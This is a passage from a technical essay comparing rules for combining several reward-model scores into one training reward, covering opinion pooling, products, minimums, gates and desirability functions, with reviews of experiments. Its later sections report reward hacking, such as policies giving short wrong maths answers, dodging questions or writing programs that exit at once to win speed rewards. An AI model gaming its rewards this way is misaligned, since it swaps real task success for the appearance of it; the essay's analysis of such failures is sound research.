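Averaging first gives 0.70 for each property and a product of 0.49. Multiplying first gives 0.9025 for half the judges and 0.2025 for the others, which average to 0.55. The results differ because judges who rate the output highly on one property also rate it highly on the other. If half the judges gave (0.95, 0.45) and the rest gave (0.45, 0.95), averaging first would still give 0.49, but multiplying first would give 0.43.

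The right order depends on why the judges disagree. If the two halves represent users with different tastes, the developer should multiply first, as with the groups of judges discussed earlier. This treats the users as a mixture of two populations, which is how Allard and colleagues interpret linear pooling. But if the true probability is 0.70 on each property for everyone, and half the judges are generous while the other half are harsh, then 0.49 is correct. Multiplying first would make differences in the judges' severity look like a real link between the properties. A halo effect would cause the same error.

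A long-running dispute about pooling concerns the same choice. In an example from Easwaran and colleagues, two people consider two coin tosses that both regard as independent. One gives each toss a 1/3 chance of heads, and the other gives each a 2/3 chance. Averaging their probabilities for the four possible results gives two heads a probability of 5/18, or about 0.28. But the average chance of heads on each toss is 1/2, so if the tosses were independent, two heads would have a probability of 0.25. The tosses are therefore correlated under the averaged probabilities, which neither person believes.

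Carl Wagner replied to a similar example in 1985 that one should obviously average the chances for each coin first and then multiply. Easwaran and colleagues agree that this is sometimes right, but object that nothing in linear pooling itself requires it. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized*, offer a more principled version, where a group first pools its opinions about basic events and then uses the results to constrain the probabilities of events derived from them. For a chatbot output, acceptability on each property would be a basic event, and acceptability on all of them would be a derived event.

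But the correlation isn't always a flaw. If one of the two people must be right about both coins, a head on the first toss is evidence for the person who said 2/3, so it makes a second head more likely. Dietrich and List doubt that pooling should always preserve independence, and Allard and colleagues, like Genest and Zidek, reject this as a general requirement.

With geometric or multiplicative pooling, the order matters in a different way. In the next table, one judge assigns probabilities (0.95, 0.95) and the other (0.45, 0.45). The middle column shows the probability of "both" after pooling the judges' probabilities for all four combinations of verdicts (both properties acceptable, only the first, only the second, neither). The last column shows the result of multiplying each judge's two probabilities first, then pooling the products as opinions about a single yes-or-no claim, "acceptable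 on both".

| Rule | Pool each property, then multiply | Pool all four combinations | Multiply, then pool "both" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Geometric | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Multiplicative | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.70 |

Easwaran and colleagues prove that if every judge regards two questions as independent, multiplicative pooling over all combinations of answers keeps them independent. This is why the first two multiplicative entries agree. Their proof also works for geometric pooling. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) lists a similar property, factorization preservation, for multiplicative pooling.

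The last column differs because it discards information. "Not acceptable on both" combines three outcomes and ignores how likely the judges think each one is. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives a simple example of the problem this can cause. Exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. Averaging log-odds separately for each event gives each one 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. Pooling the full distributions and rescaling once, as Dietrich and List define geometric pooling, gives each event one-third.

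Dietrich and List also state that all three kinds of rule fail to preserve independence in general, apart from rules that simply copy one judge. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only the combinations of answers to the two independent questions. If a third question is added, pooling can make the first two dependent. Suppose two judges agree that an output has a 0.5 chance of being acceptable on each of two properties, independently. They also agree that a user will be satisfied with probability 0.9 if both properties hold and 0.5 otherwise. If a developer applies multiplicative pooling to all eight combinations of answers, each property's probability rises to 0.57 and the probability of both rises to 0.35, more than the 0.32 it would be if the properties were still independent. The developer can keep them independent by pooling the judges' answers about the two properties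 alone, without the question about satisfaction.

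## Other rules that penalise a weak property

After pooling, a developer still has to combine one probability per property into a single score. Many rules besides the log-sum rule penalise a weak property, but they differ in how far strength on other properties can make up for it. For example, suppose an even output has a 0.7 chance of being acceptable on each of two properties, while an uneven output has chances of 0.5 and 0.98. The product is 0.49 for both outputs.

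| Rule | Even | Uneven | Lowest chance that can be offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of log-odds | 1.69 | 3.89 | no limit |
| Average probability | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| Log-sum rule | −0.71 | −0.71 | 0.49 |
| Geometric mean, √(p₁p₂) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Threshold of 0.6 on each | pass | fail | 0.60 |
| Minimum | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The last column gives the lowest chance on the first property at which the even output, with its second property made certain, would still do as well as before. Strength on one property cannot make up for weakness on another under the minimum, but it can make up for any weakness under the plain sum.

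The log-sum rule's place in the middle of the table depends on the references, because the rule becomes nearly the same as the plain sum when they are far too high. Raising both references by 3 points of reward score turns the tie into a lead of 3.1 to 1 for the uneven output, and raising them by 5 points makes the lead 6.9 to 1. The plain sum gives a lead of 9 to 1 (odds of 49 against 5.4) whatever the references are.

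### How failures overlap

The minimum is the upper Fréchet bound on the joint probability. It equals that probability when failing on one property implies failing on every weaker one, as with the two flow requirements for the inhaled powder.

The average suits the opposite case, in which no judge rejects an output on more than one property. The joint probability then equals its lower bound, and ranking outputs by it is the same as ranking them by their average probability. The average, the product and the minimum therefore correspond to different assumptions about how failures overlap.

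| Assumption about failures | Even | Uneven | Rule with the same ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | 0.40 | 0.48 | average |
| They are independent | 0.49 | 0.49 | product |
| Each implies all weaker ones | 0.70 | 0.50 | minimum |

The minimum is the most optimistic of the three as an estimate of joint acceptability, although it looks cautious because it penalises a weak property most. A developer who wanted the highest guaranteed joint probability would pick the uneven output.

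The minimum also depends only on the weakest property. An output scoring 0.7 on both properties ties with one scoring 0.7 and 0.99, although under independence the second is 1.4 times as likely to be acceptable on both. Taking the minimum requires scores on a common scale. Raw reward scores have arbitrary offsets, so their minimum is meaningless, but centred scores are enough for best-of-k selection because the sigmoid doesn't change which score is lowest.

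### Thresholds and gates

With a threshold of 0.6, an output at 0.61 on both properties passes and one at 0.59 and 0.99 fails, although the second is more likely to be acceptable on both if the properties are independent (0.58 against 0.37). Thresholds make more sense when the verdicts are nearly certain. If every probability is 0 or 1, the product, the minimum and the threshold all agree, and independence no longer matters because a fixed verdict can't vary with another. Using a hard threshold therefore means assuming that the verdicts contain no errors, instead of assuming that the properties are independent.

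Thresholds often appear in training against rubrics, where a language model checks an answer against a list of criteria. The standard reward, according to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), is the weighted share of criteria met, so an answer can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. One alternative treats a group of criteria as a single item that counts only if all of them hold, and adds its score to those of the remaining criteria. Suppose a rubric has six equally weighted criteria, three of them critical, and an answer misses one critical criterion. The standard reward is 0.83, but if the three critical criteria form one group that keeps their combined weight, the reward is 0.50.

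A gate goes further and cancels the whole reward. *Bank-World*, the test of AI agents on banking tasks, gives no reward if the agent fails any mandatory criterion. In single-turn tasks, the program subtracts 1 from the weighted share of criteria met for each such failure, then sets any negative result to zero. The share can't exceed 1, so a single failure reduces the reward to zero. A gate can thus be written as a weighted sum with a floor of zero and a penalty too large for the other criteria to offset.

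*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate gate for questions about images. It labels each criterion essential or additional. The reward falls to zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more score at least 0.5 but less than 1. Before the gate is applied, each criterion's scores are stretched across the group of responses to the same question, so that small differences count. If every response in the group fails a criterion, a cap keeps the best one from getting full credit, but it can still get 0.5 and pass the gate if it scores 1 on every other essential criterion. Whether a response passes therefore depends partly on the other responses in its group.

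*FACES* (2026) compared four rules for scoring replies in emotional-support conversations, without using them for training. The weighted sum ranked 11 critical failures (2.4%) in its top quarter of replies. The other three rules ranked none there. These were a gate, a geometric mean and a Tchebycheff rule, which scores a reply by its largest shortfall. Replies that had good "cognitive" scores but a critically weak support strategy or final answer got 103% of the average reward under the weighted sum and 28% under the gate. The comparison supports penalising weak properties, but it can't show which of the three penalising rules is best, because all three kept critical failures out of the top quarter.

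### Desirability functions

*Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) credits the idea of multiplying scores to Harrington, who proposed it for industrial quality control. *Bootstrap Confidence Regions for Optimal Operating Conditions in Response Surface Methodology* (2007) dates Harrington's work to 1965 and a later version by Derringer and Suich to 1980.

NIST's *Multiple responses*, a handbook page from the US standards agency, explains the reasoning. A product with one characteristic outside its limits is completely unacceptable, however good the others are. Each measured characteristic y therefore gets a desirability d between 0 and 1. For a characteristic that should be high, with lower limit L and target T,

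d = 0 if y < L, ((y − L)/(T − L))^s if L ≤ y ≤ T, and 1 if y > T

A large exponent s keeps d low until y is close to the target. The overall desirability of k characteristics is the geometric mean of their individual desirabilities, (d₁ × … × d_k)^(1/k), which is zero if any of them is zero.

Derringer and Suich's example is a compound for tyre treads. They used 20 experiments with different amounts of silica, sulfur and a coupling agent to predict the compound's abrasion resistance, stiffness, stretch and hardness. The best recipe had desirabilities of 0.34, 1.0, 0.49 and 0.76 for these properties, with a geometric mean of 0.596.

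All four predicted values are within their limits, and the 0.34 for abrasion resistance measures how far its predicted value is from its limit towards its target. The product of the four desirabilities, 0.13, is therefore not a 13% chance that a tyre is good. The chance that a real batch meets every limit depends on how wrong the predictions may be, which desirability does not take into account. NIST warns that the models fit poorly here, especially for stiffness. The method assumes that someone has drawn the ramps so that equal desirabilities are equally good, rather than that the properties are independent.

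The choice of ramps can decide the result. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) notes that the product falls to zero wherever one criterion reaches its worst value, so the method avoids extreme solutions partly because of the particular ramps used. The study also distinguishes the exponents that shape the ramps from the weights in the geometric mean. But on the sloping part of a ramp, doubling the exponent has the same effect as doubling the weight, so a developer who means to adjust only a property's curve can also change its importance.

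### The geometric mean without the logarithm

Taking a root preserves order, so the geometric mean ranks outputs as the product does, and best-of-k selection picks the same output under either rule. The logarithm of the geometric mean is the log-sum divided by the number of properties, n. Training on that logarithm is therefore the same as training on the log-sum with a KL penalty n times as strong.

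Training on the geometric mean itself is different. Compare two improvements at γ = 1, each raising both properties by 0.1.

| Improvement on both properties | Extra weight, log-sum rule | Extra weight, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| From 0.1 to 0.2 | × 4.0 | × 1.1 |
| From 0.8 to 0.9 | × 1.27 | × 1.1 |

The log-sum rule rewards the first improvement far more than the second because the first quadruples the joint probability. The geometric mean rises by 0.1 in both rows, so it rewards them equally. It therefore favours improvements much less strongly than the log-sum rule on hard prompts, where every output is poor. At γ = 1, it also can't increase one output's weight relative to another's by more than a factor of e, about 2.7. This limits the damage from an overconfident verdict near zero, which could divide an output's weight by thousands under the log-sum rule.

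*C-MORAL* (Gao, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) uses a geometric mean of property scores to train language models that modify drug molecules. The scores look like the probabilities in the log-sum rule. A property that needs to improve gets σ(α(v − T)), where v is its value, T is the target and α sets the steepness. A property that should stay within a band gets the product of two sigmoids, one for each edge. But a preference probability's curve is fitted to comparisons, whereas Gao and colleagues chose the steepness from the size of the required improvement. They also centred the curve on the target, so a property exactly at its target scores 0.5 whatever its chance of being good enough.

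They also call the geometric mean a continuous approximation of the minimum, but the approximation is loose, since the uneven output gets 0.70 from the geometric mean and 0.50 from the minimum. Their argument about trade-offs is better. Suppose the best attainable pairs of scores (a, b) satisfy √a + √b = 1. The sum is then highest at the ends, (1, 0) and (0, 1), where one property scores zero, while the product is highest in the middle, at (0.25, 0.25).

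*OneTrans-GSR* (2026) uses a weighted geometric mean as the reward for training a model that arranges items on a shopping page at ByteDance. Its four objectives are clicks, orders, sales value and repeat purchases. For each objective, the system rescales the scores of the pages generated for one request to run from 0 to 1, then raises any score below 0.0001 to 0.0001. This floor keeps a single zero from making the whole reward zero. But with four equal weights, the page with the lowest score on one objective still gets only a tenth of the reward that a top score there would give it, even if all the pages were nearly equal on that objective before rescaling. The paper doesn't treat the scores as calibrated estimates, so their weighted product can't be read as a joint probability.

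### The soft minimum

A soft minimum is a compromise between the average and the minimum. For scores r₁ to rₙ and a setting β > 0, it is

−β log mean exp(−r/β)

With β = 0.1, it gives 0.70 for the even output's probabilities and 0.57 for the uneven output's. The two outputs tie when β is about 0.7, and the uneven one scores higher at larger values, as it does under the average.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the formula from a game against an adversary. A developer is unsure of an output's reward r and has a distribution p over its possible values, perhaps from several reward models. The adversary replaces p with another distribution Q to make the average reward as low as possible, but pays for moving away from p:

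lowest value, over all Q, of: average of r under Q + β · KL(Q ‖ p)

The adversary's best choice is Q*(r) ∝ p(r) · exp(−r/β), which shifts probability towards low rewards. This is the same calculation that gave the ideal result of KL-penalised training, with the sign of the reward reversed. Substituting Q* into the expression gives −β log of the average of exp(−r/β) under p, which is the soft minimum when p gives every score equal weight. The result approaches the mean as β grows, because the penalty keeps Q* close to p, and the minimum as β shrinks to zero, because Q* can then put all its probability on the lowest score.

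Some developers use a simpler formula, the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami and colleagues show that it matches the soft minimum exactly when the possible rewards are normally distributed and the multiple is 1/(2β). It can be badly wrong for a few scattered scores. At β = 0.1 it rates the uneven output at 0.45, which is lower than either of that output's scores, so no choice of Q over the actual scores could produce it.

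The derivation is for the case where several reward models estimate the same reward and the developer doesn't know which to believe. If the scores are instead for different properties, p becomes a set of weights on the properties, and the adversary shifts weight towards the weak ones. The soft minimum then protects against having chosen the wrong weights. It requires no assumption about whether failures coincide, and it doesn't estimate the chance that all the properties hold.

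### A sum of logs and a log of sums

The soft minimum is also called "log-sum-exp", which is easily confused with the log-sum rule. Taking logarithms before combining the probabilities gives a different result from taking them afterwards. For the curt refusal, with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.999, the sum of the logarithms is −2.30, but the logarithm of the average is −0.60, because the one high probability raises the average.

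Hahami and colleagues derive another logarithm of an average, β log mean exp(r/β), by applying Bayes' rule to an uncertain reward without an adversary. This value is never below the mean reward, so uncertainty raises an output's score. The soft minimum has the same form with two minus signs added, which make the lowest scores dominate.

Applied to log-probabilities, the soft minimum ranges from the logarithm of the geometric mean (large β) to the logarithm of the minimum (small β), so lowering β moves the ranking from the log-sum rule's to the minimum's. At β = 1 it is the logarithm of the harmonic mean, and the harmonic mean is 0.70 for the even output and 0.66 for the uneven one. But 0.66 can't be a joint probability, because the uneven output has only a 0.5 chance of being acceptable on its weaker property. The Clayton copula, a statistical model of positive dependence, does give a joint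 probability, and its limits are the product and the minimum. At one parameter setting it gives 1/(1/p₁ + 1/p₂ − 1), which is 0.54 for the even output and 0.49 for the uneven one.

The log-sum rule behaves like a soft minimum when an output is well above its references. There, log σ(t) is close to −exp(−t), so adding log-sigmoids ranks outputs almost exactly as the soft minimum of their centred scores does at β = 1. The rule therefore gives the most weight to the weakest property in this region, although it is nearly a plain sum far below the references.

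Gao and colleagues use a soft minimum in a second version of their method. They first standardise each property's scores within a group of four molecules generated from the same prompt. If a molecule's standardised scores on two properties differ by one point, the lower-scoring property gets 73% of the weight in training and the other gets 27%. They call this form "mathematically mandatory" because standardised scores can be negative, which rules out a geometric mean, but an ordinary minimum would also work with negative numbers. Standardised scores also don't show whether a molecule meets the target, since the best of four molecules that all miss it still gets a positive score.

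### Fair division

In 1950, John Nash proposed a solution to the problem of how parties who can all gain from a deal should share the gains. As *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) explains, the solution maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point, which is what each of them gets if there is no deal. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, here with a weight bᵢ for each party:

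Σ bᵢ log(gainᵢ)

*Nash Gradient Aggregation as Risk Budgeting* (2026) notes that a small increase in one party's gain raises the weighted sum of log-gains at the rate bᵢ/gainᵢ, where bᵢ is that party's weight. With equal weights, the sum therefore rises fastest when the increase goes to the party that has gained least.

Nash's rule resembles the log-sum rule if the properties are treated as the parties and the reference response as the disagreement point, but it takes the logarithm of the centred score without first applying a sigmoid. Multiplying all the scores for one property by 10 therefore leaves the ranking unchanged, whereas it would change every probability for that property in the log-sum rule. The total is undefined if an output scores at or below the reference on any property, and it has no upper limit as one score rises. For example, an output with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.999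 of being acceptable on two properties has centred scores of 0.41 and 6.91, whose product is 2.80. An output with a probability of 0.8 on both has a product of 1.92. Nash's rule ranks the first output higher, though under independence it is less likely to be acceptable on both properties (0.60 against 0.64).

Bargaining rules are justified by conditions that a fair settlement should meet, and different conditions lead to different rules. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) compares three rules for two people sharing a pie. The first person values a share x at x. The second values the remainder at √(1 − x), so each extra slice adds less value for them than the one before. Nash's rule gives the first person two-thirds of the pie. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives both people the same fraction of the most they could have received, and the egalitarian rule makes the smallest gain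 as large as possible. Both give the first person about 0.62 of the pie. The example involves no uncertainty or probability.

Lu and Jiang use Nash bargaining to choose each small update to a language model during training, not to score its outputs. The training objectives are the bargaining parties, and each one's gain is how much the update improves it. Their algorithm searches for weights that make each objective's weight times its gain about 1. If an update would improve helpfulness by 0.2 and harmlessness by 0.05, their weights would have to be about 5 and 20.

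An undefined total is a problem in training because some objective is often below its disagreement point. *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) therefore replaces each gain with its softplus, a smooth function that is always positive and nearly equal to the gain when the gain is large. The usual softplus of a gain g is log(1 + e^g). Its logarithm is close to a straight line when g is negative and close to log g when g is large.

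### Diminishing utility

Economists have a different reason for a curve of nearly that shape. The Inada conditions describe how useful a good such as bread should be to a person. More is always better, but each extra loaf adds less, the first crumbs are worth an enormous amount, and the benefit of another loaf eventually shrinks to nothing. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, base the Inada Reward Transformation on them. For a reward score r, a threshold τ, a penalty factor k and a curvature c, it is

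- k(r − τ) if r ≤ τ
- U(r − τ + 1) if r > τ, where U(C) = (C^(1−c) − 1)/(1 − c), or log C when c = 1

The developer adds the transformed scores. The transformation is a straight line below the threshold, so each point below it lowers the total by k points, however bad the output already is.

With thresholds at the references and with k = 2 and c = 1 (the settings that did best in the paper's search), the even output scores 1.23 and the uneven one 1.59. The uneven output scores higher because it is exactly at one threshold, where there is no penalty yet, and the logarithm still adds a lot for its strong property. The softplus version of Nash's rule also scores it higher. The log-sigmoid flattens much sooner. At a 0.98 chance, its slope is 0.02, compared with 0.20 for the Inada curve.

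Below a threshold, the penalty soon becomes hard to offset. The curt refusal loses 4.39 points for its unhelpfulness and would need a harmlessness score 80 points above the reference to make up for them. With c = 2, no property could add more than 1 point. The transformation doesn't require independence or calibrated probabilities, but it assumes that the developer knows how quickly extra quality loses its value and that scores on different properties measure value in the same units.

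Maura-Rivero and colleagues transformed only the harmlessness score in their experiments, so two extra points of helpfulness could offset each point of harmlessness below the threshold, however large the shortfall. They also set the threshold to 0 for every prompt, which had made the log-sigmoid do worse in Wang and colleagues' tests.

### Four rules on the same candidates

*Risk-Sensitive Reward Composition for Conditional GFlowNets* (Ribeiro dos Santos and Pöhner, 2026) compares several of these rules directly. A GFlowNet is a model that learns to generate objects with probability proportional to a reward. In drug design, the reward may have to combine scores for how well a molecule binds to each of several shapes a protein can take. The study used artificial scores on sets of 1,024 candidates. These sets are small enough to calculate exactly what each rule would favour, so training errors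 don't affect the comparison.

Their own rule averages only the worst part of the scores and takes the least favourable result over a range of weights near the stated ones. Like the soft minimum, it guards against wrong weights. In their example, the weights are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Candidate A scores 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10, and candidate B scores 0.62, 0.60 and 0.58. The weighted average ranks A higher, by 0.72 to 0.60. Averaging the worst half of the weight gives A 0.50 and B 0.59. Averaging the worst quarter gives each candidate's minimum score, 0.10 for A and 0.58 for B. A weighted geometric mean would also rank B higher, by 0.60 to 0.53.

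The table shows how much probability each rule puts on candidates that meet every requirement. The figure after the slash is the effective number of different candidates among them.

| Requirement | Their rule | Minimum | Geometric mean | Desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bind every shape | 0.370 / 145 | 0.370 / 145 | 0.256 / 157 | 0.365 / 62 |
| Reach a minimum overall, avoid other shapes | 0.752 / 10 | 0.752 / 10 | 0.233 / 42 | 0.254 / 22 |
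| Never bind certain shapes | 0.433 / 153 | 0.434 / 153 | 0.317 / 165 | 0.502 / 52 |
| Combine within groups, then across them | 0.102 / 29 | 0.111 / 29 | 0.052 / 32 | 0.051 / 18 |

Their rule and the minimum are almost indistinguishable. The geometric mean puts less probability on successful candidates in every row, and Ribeiro dos Santos and Pöhner attribute this to the way it lets one score offset another. Desirability does best in the third row but spreads its probability across a third as many candidates. Its ramp gives every score above the 95th percentile the same top value, so a small set of candidates gets most of the probability.

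The test favours the minimum, at least in the first row. A candidate succeeds there if every score reaches a threshold, which happens exactly when its lowest score does. The scores are exact, so they fully determine whether a candidate succeeds. If they were instead probabilities of independent verdicts, the product would be the right measure of success and the minimum would only approximate it.

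Refusing all offsets also has a drawback. In the second row, their rule and the minimum gave 89.6% of candidates the same tiny reward, compared with 38.7% for the geometric mean. A model in training could not learn from that reward which of those candidates were closer to succeeding.

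## What happens when systems are trained or selected by these rules

In training, unlike in a calculation over 1,024 known candidates, the scores come from reward models that make mistakes, and the policy learns to exploit those mistakes. The log-sum rule could therefore improve results for reasons that have little to do with probability. It reduces the influence of very high scores, which reward models often get wrong, and it penalises outputs that score poorly on any one property, as taking the minimum score also does. An experiment would support reading the sum as a joint probability only if it showed that outputs are acceptable on every property about as often as their sums imply.

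### Helpfulness and harmlessness together

Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned a small version of Google's PaLM 2 language model on the preferred replies in Anthropic's helpfulness data. They trained two reward models, one per property, with 220 million parameters each, on half of Anthropic's comparisons and kept the other half for training the policy. For the runs that combined both scores, they used only prompts from the helpfulness data and trained for 20,000 steps at each of several penalty strengths.

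The baseline was a weighted sum of raw scores. Weights from 0.1 to 0.9 were tried, and the reported results use the best one, which was 0.5 for best-of-k selection and 0.6 on helpfulness for training. An output counted as a win if a larger reward model, not used in training, scored it above the base policy's median on both properties.

The log-sum rule won more often than the weighted sum at every distance from the base policy, in both selection and training. Under the weighted sum, the win rate eventually fell as training moved the policy further away, which suggests that the policy was exploiting the reward models. Damping clearly explains part of the difference, because the transformed score also beat the raw one at every distance when Wang and colleagues trained on a single property, with nothing to combine. Training on the transformed score also produced replies with fewer bulleted lists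 and fewer suggestions to see a therapist or lawyer, both of which the reward models scored too highly.

Their case for a separate AND effect rests on best-of-k selection, which stays close to the base policy. Its KL divergence from the base is at most log k − (k − 1)/k, or about 4.3 at k = 191, while the trained policies they examined most closely had a divergence of about 14. A policy that close to the base has little opportunity to exploit a reward model, so they attribute the gain there "mainly to the logical AND effect". Best-of-k also supports their case because the transformation can't change which output wins on a single property, so any gain in selection must come from how the rule combines the two scores.

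They also plotted each output's two scores against each other. The scores were often similar under the log-sum rule, but one was often much higher than the other under the weighted sum. This held for both best-of-191 selection and the trained policies.

These results are good evidence that the rule favours balanced outputs, but they can't show that the product of probabilities is the reason. The following example has four outputs, with each score measured from the base policy's median, and assumes that the evaluating model agrees exactly with the reward models.

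| Output | Centred scores | Plain sum | Product of probabilities | Minimum score | Counts as a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0, 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.53 | 1.0 | yes |
| B | −0.5, 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.36 | −0.5 | no |
| C | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.1 | yes |
| D | −0.1, 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.45 | −0.1 | no |

The log-sum rule picks the winner between A and B, which the plain sum doesn't, but between C and D it picks D, which loses. If the joint reading is right, D is the better choice, with a 0.45 chance of being acceptable on both properties compared with 0.28 for C. But the evaluation turns each score into a pass or fail at the median, so choosing the output with the higher minimum score would be correct for both pairs. The evaluation therefore rewards balance in general, and a rule unrelated to joint probability might have done even better.

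As in the single-property runs, γ was far below 1. It ranged from about 0.014 to 0.106, so even the heaviest penalty raised the product to roughly the ninth power.

### The missing calibration check

A direct test would take fairly little work. A researcher could collect outputs whose product of sigmoids is close to 0.5, have people compare each one with its references on both properties, and count how often both verdicts are favourable. With 400 outputs, a result more than about five percentage points away from 50% would be hard to attribute to chance. If each property's win rate matched its predicted probability but the rate of two favourable verdicts didn't match the product, the likely cause would be dependence between the verdicts.

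Wang and colleagues didn't make this check, and no later study seems to have made it either. Fu and colleagues came closest. They compared predicted preference probabilities with actual win rates and found that the two matched less well above a predicted probability of about 0.8, but this checks only one factor of a product. With two properties, any product above 0.64 requires at least one factor above 0.8, so the probabilities should be trusted least for the outputs that the log-sum rule scores highest.

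### Damping high scores and penalising low ones

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested their Inada transformation on the same Anthropic data. They used Gemma 2B, a small Google model, as the policy and as the starting point for the two reward models. They trained a baseline policy on a plain sum of the scores and a second policy on the same sum with only the harmlessness score transformed. A larger Gemma model then compared the two policies' replies.

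Excluding ties, the transformed version won 75% of the comparisons on harmlessness and 52% of those on helpfulness. But 55% of the harmlessness comparisons were ties. Counting each tie as half a win, the transformed version had a preference rate of 0.61 on harmlessness and 0.52 on helpfulness.

They then switched off each half of the transformation in turn. One half damps harmlessness scores above the threshold, and the other doubles the penalty below it.

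| Version of the harmlessness score | Harmlessness: wins without ties | Preference rate | Helpfulness: wins without ties | Preference rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damping and extra penalty | 75% | 0.61 | 52% | 0.52 |
| Damping only | 88% | 0.57 | 7% | 0.27 |
| Extra penalty only | 65% | 0.57 | 60% | 0.59 |

The 88% is less impressive than it looks, because 82% of those comparisons were ties. The policy trained with damping alone had learned to dodge questions. This is puzzling, because damping the harmlessness score should weaken the incentive to dodge, and it may mean that training was unstable. The extra penalty alone did about as well as the full transformation, with a slightly higher preference rate when the two properties are averaged. In this experiment, penalising low scores seems to have mattered more than damping high ones.

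The experiment did not test whether the sum measures the chance that a reply is both helpful and harmless. One score kept its raw scale, and the evaluating model judged helpfulness and harmlessness on separate sets of prompts, so no reply was judged on both. Much of the improvement also came from stopping a crude exploit. For example, when asked for hot dog toppings, the policy trained on the plain sum suggested none, added a smiley face and said it was not a doctor.

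For a single score, how much damping helps depends on the model and the training method. The log-sigmoid-centred version tested by Fu and colleagues won 53.8% of comparisons before they corrected for length, but failed to beat its starting model after the correction. Its replies were 73% longer than the starting model's. On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations marked out of ten, it scored 4.82 against the starting model's 4.56. They later compared raw scores with their own method, which trains on the sigmoid without the logarithm, on four models. Raw scores led to collapse on several of them, but not on the newer Qwen3-4B-Base. With one training method on that model, raw scores finished slightly ahead, with a win rate of about 0.84 against 0.81.

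### An easy property can crowd out a hard one

In Yuan and colleagues' maths training run, accuracy fell by about two thirds in five steps while the total reward rose, because the policy switched to answers that were short and correctly formatted but wrong. Such answers earn about two of the three available points and require no mathematical skill.

The training method, GRPO, makes it hard to recover from this. It samples a group of outputs for each prompt (eight here) and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Once nearly every answer is a short guess, a group may contain no correct answer to reinforce.

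Yuan and colleagues kept the weighted sum but adjusted its weights during training, giving more weight to any score that lagged behind the others, fluctuated or stopped improving. The table shows Qwen3-4B-Instruct's averages over three sets of maths problems.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
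| Double weight on accuracy | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 80.1 |
| Adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

Training with equal weights made the model much worse at mathematics, and doubling the weight on accuracy recovered less than half of the drop. Yet both fixed weightings scored better than the adaptive one on the plain average.

On the easiest problems, the policy trained with adaptive weighting produced more answers that were both correct and properly formatted than the one trained with equal weights. It reached 86.6% accuracy and 93.2% format compliance, so by the Fréchet bounds at least 79.8% of its answers were both. With equal weights, accuracy was 72.0%, so the share that were both can't have been higher than that. On the hardest problems, the separate accuracy and format rates don't show which policy did better. Adaptive weighting reached 32.0% accuracy and 42.7% format compliance,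 so anywhere from 0 to 32.0% of its answers could be both, while the share for equal weights was between 0.2% and 6.8%.

The collapse did not happen with PPO, an older training method that doesn't compare outputs within a group. There, equal weights gave 54.3% accuracy, close to the untrained model's 55.9%. Adaptive weights helped little when the scores tended to rise together. For open-ended chat, scored on helpfulness, correctness and coherence, the average rose only from 78.9 to 79.5.

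*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same failure in several models of 1.7 to 30 billion parameters. In one set of runs, a policy earned a point for a correct answer and a point for using fewer than 200 tokens. When asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, the policy trained on the sum of these rewards replied with just "1", but the correct answer is 4. In programming tasks that rewarded speed, some policies wrote programs that exited immediately.

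This study also includes what seems to be the only test of summed log-sigmoids on newer models, Qwen3 with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. With correctness and brevity as the two scores, performance fell to around 0.4 times its baseline under both the log-sigmoid sum and the minimum. It stayed at about 0.9 times baseline under a gate that gave credit for brevity only when the answer was correct.

In this test, the log-sum rule could not differ from a plain sum, because each score was 0 or 1. The log-sigmoid turns 0 into one fixed number and 1 into another, so with the same reference for both scores, the transformed total is the plain sum rescaled and shifted. GRPO, in its usual form, subtracts the group's average and divides by its spread, which undoes both changes. The test therefore shows that the transformation can't help when scores record only pass or fail, but it doesn't cover sums of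 graded probabilities.

The minimum's failure is more informative because, with scores of 0 and 1, the minimum is exactly a logical AND. Li and colleagues analyse a simplified case that helps to explain this failure, in which the policy can either guess or reason. Guessing always gives a short answer, which is right 10% of the time. Reasoning gives a right answer 91% of the time, but only 10% of its answers are both right and short.

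| Reward | Guessing | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| AND | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 for a right answer, plus 1 if it is also short | 0.20 | 1.01 |

The plain sum favours guessing. Li and colleagues prove that an idealised version of GRPO then eventually trains the policy to guess every time, even if it starts out mostly reasoning. Their proof covers every rule that treats the two scores alike and gives a higher reward for one success than for none. It doesn't cover an AND, which gives no reward for one success, but in this example an AND doesn't reward reasoning more than guessing either.

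The gate treats a long correct answer as better than a short wrong one. A developer who agrees with this ranking sees brevity as a bonus, so joint acceptability isn't what they want. Even a perfectly calibrated log-probability of "correct and short" would be the wrong thing for them to maximise.

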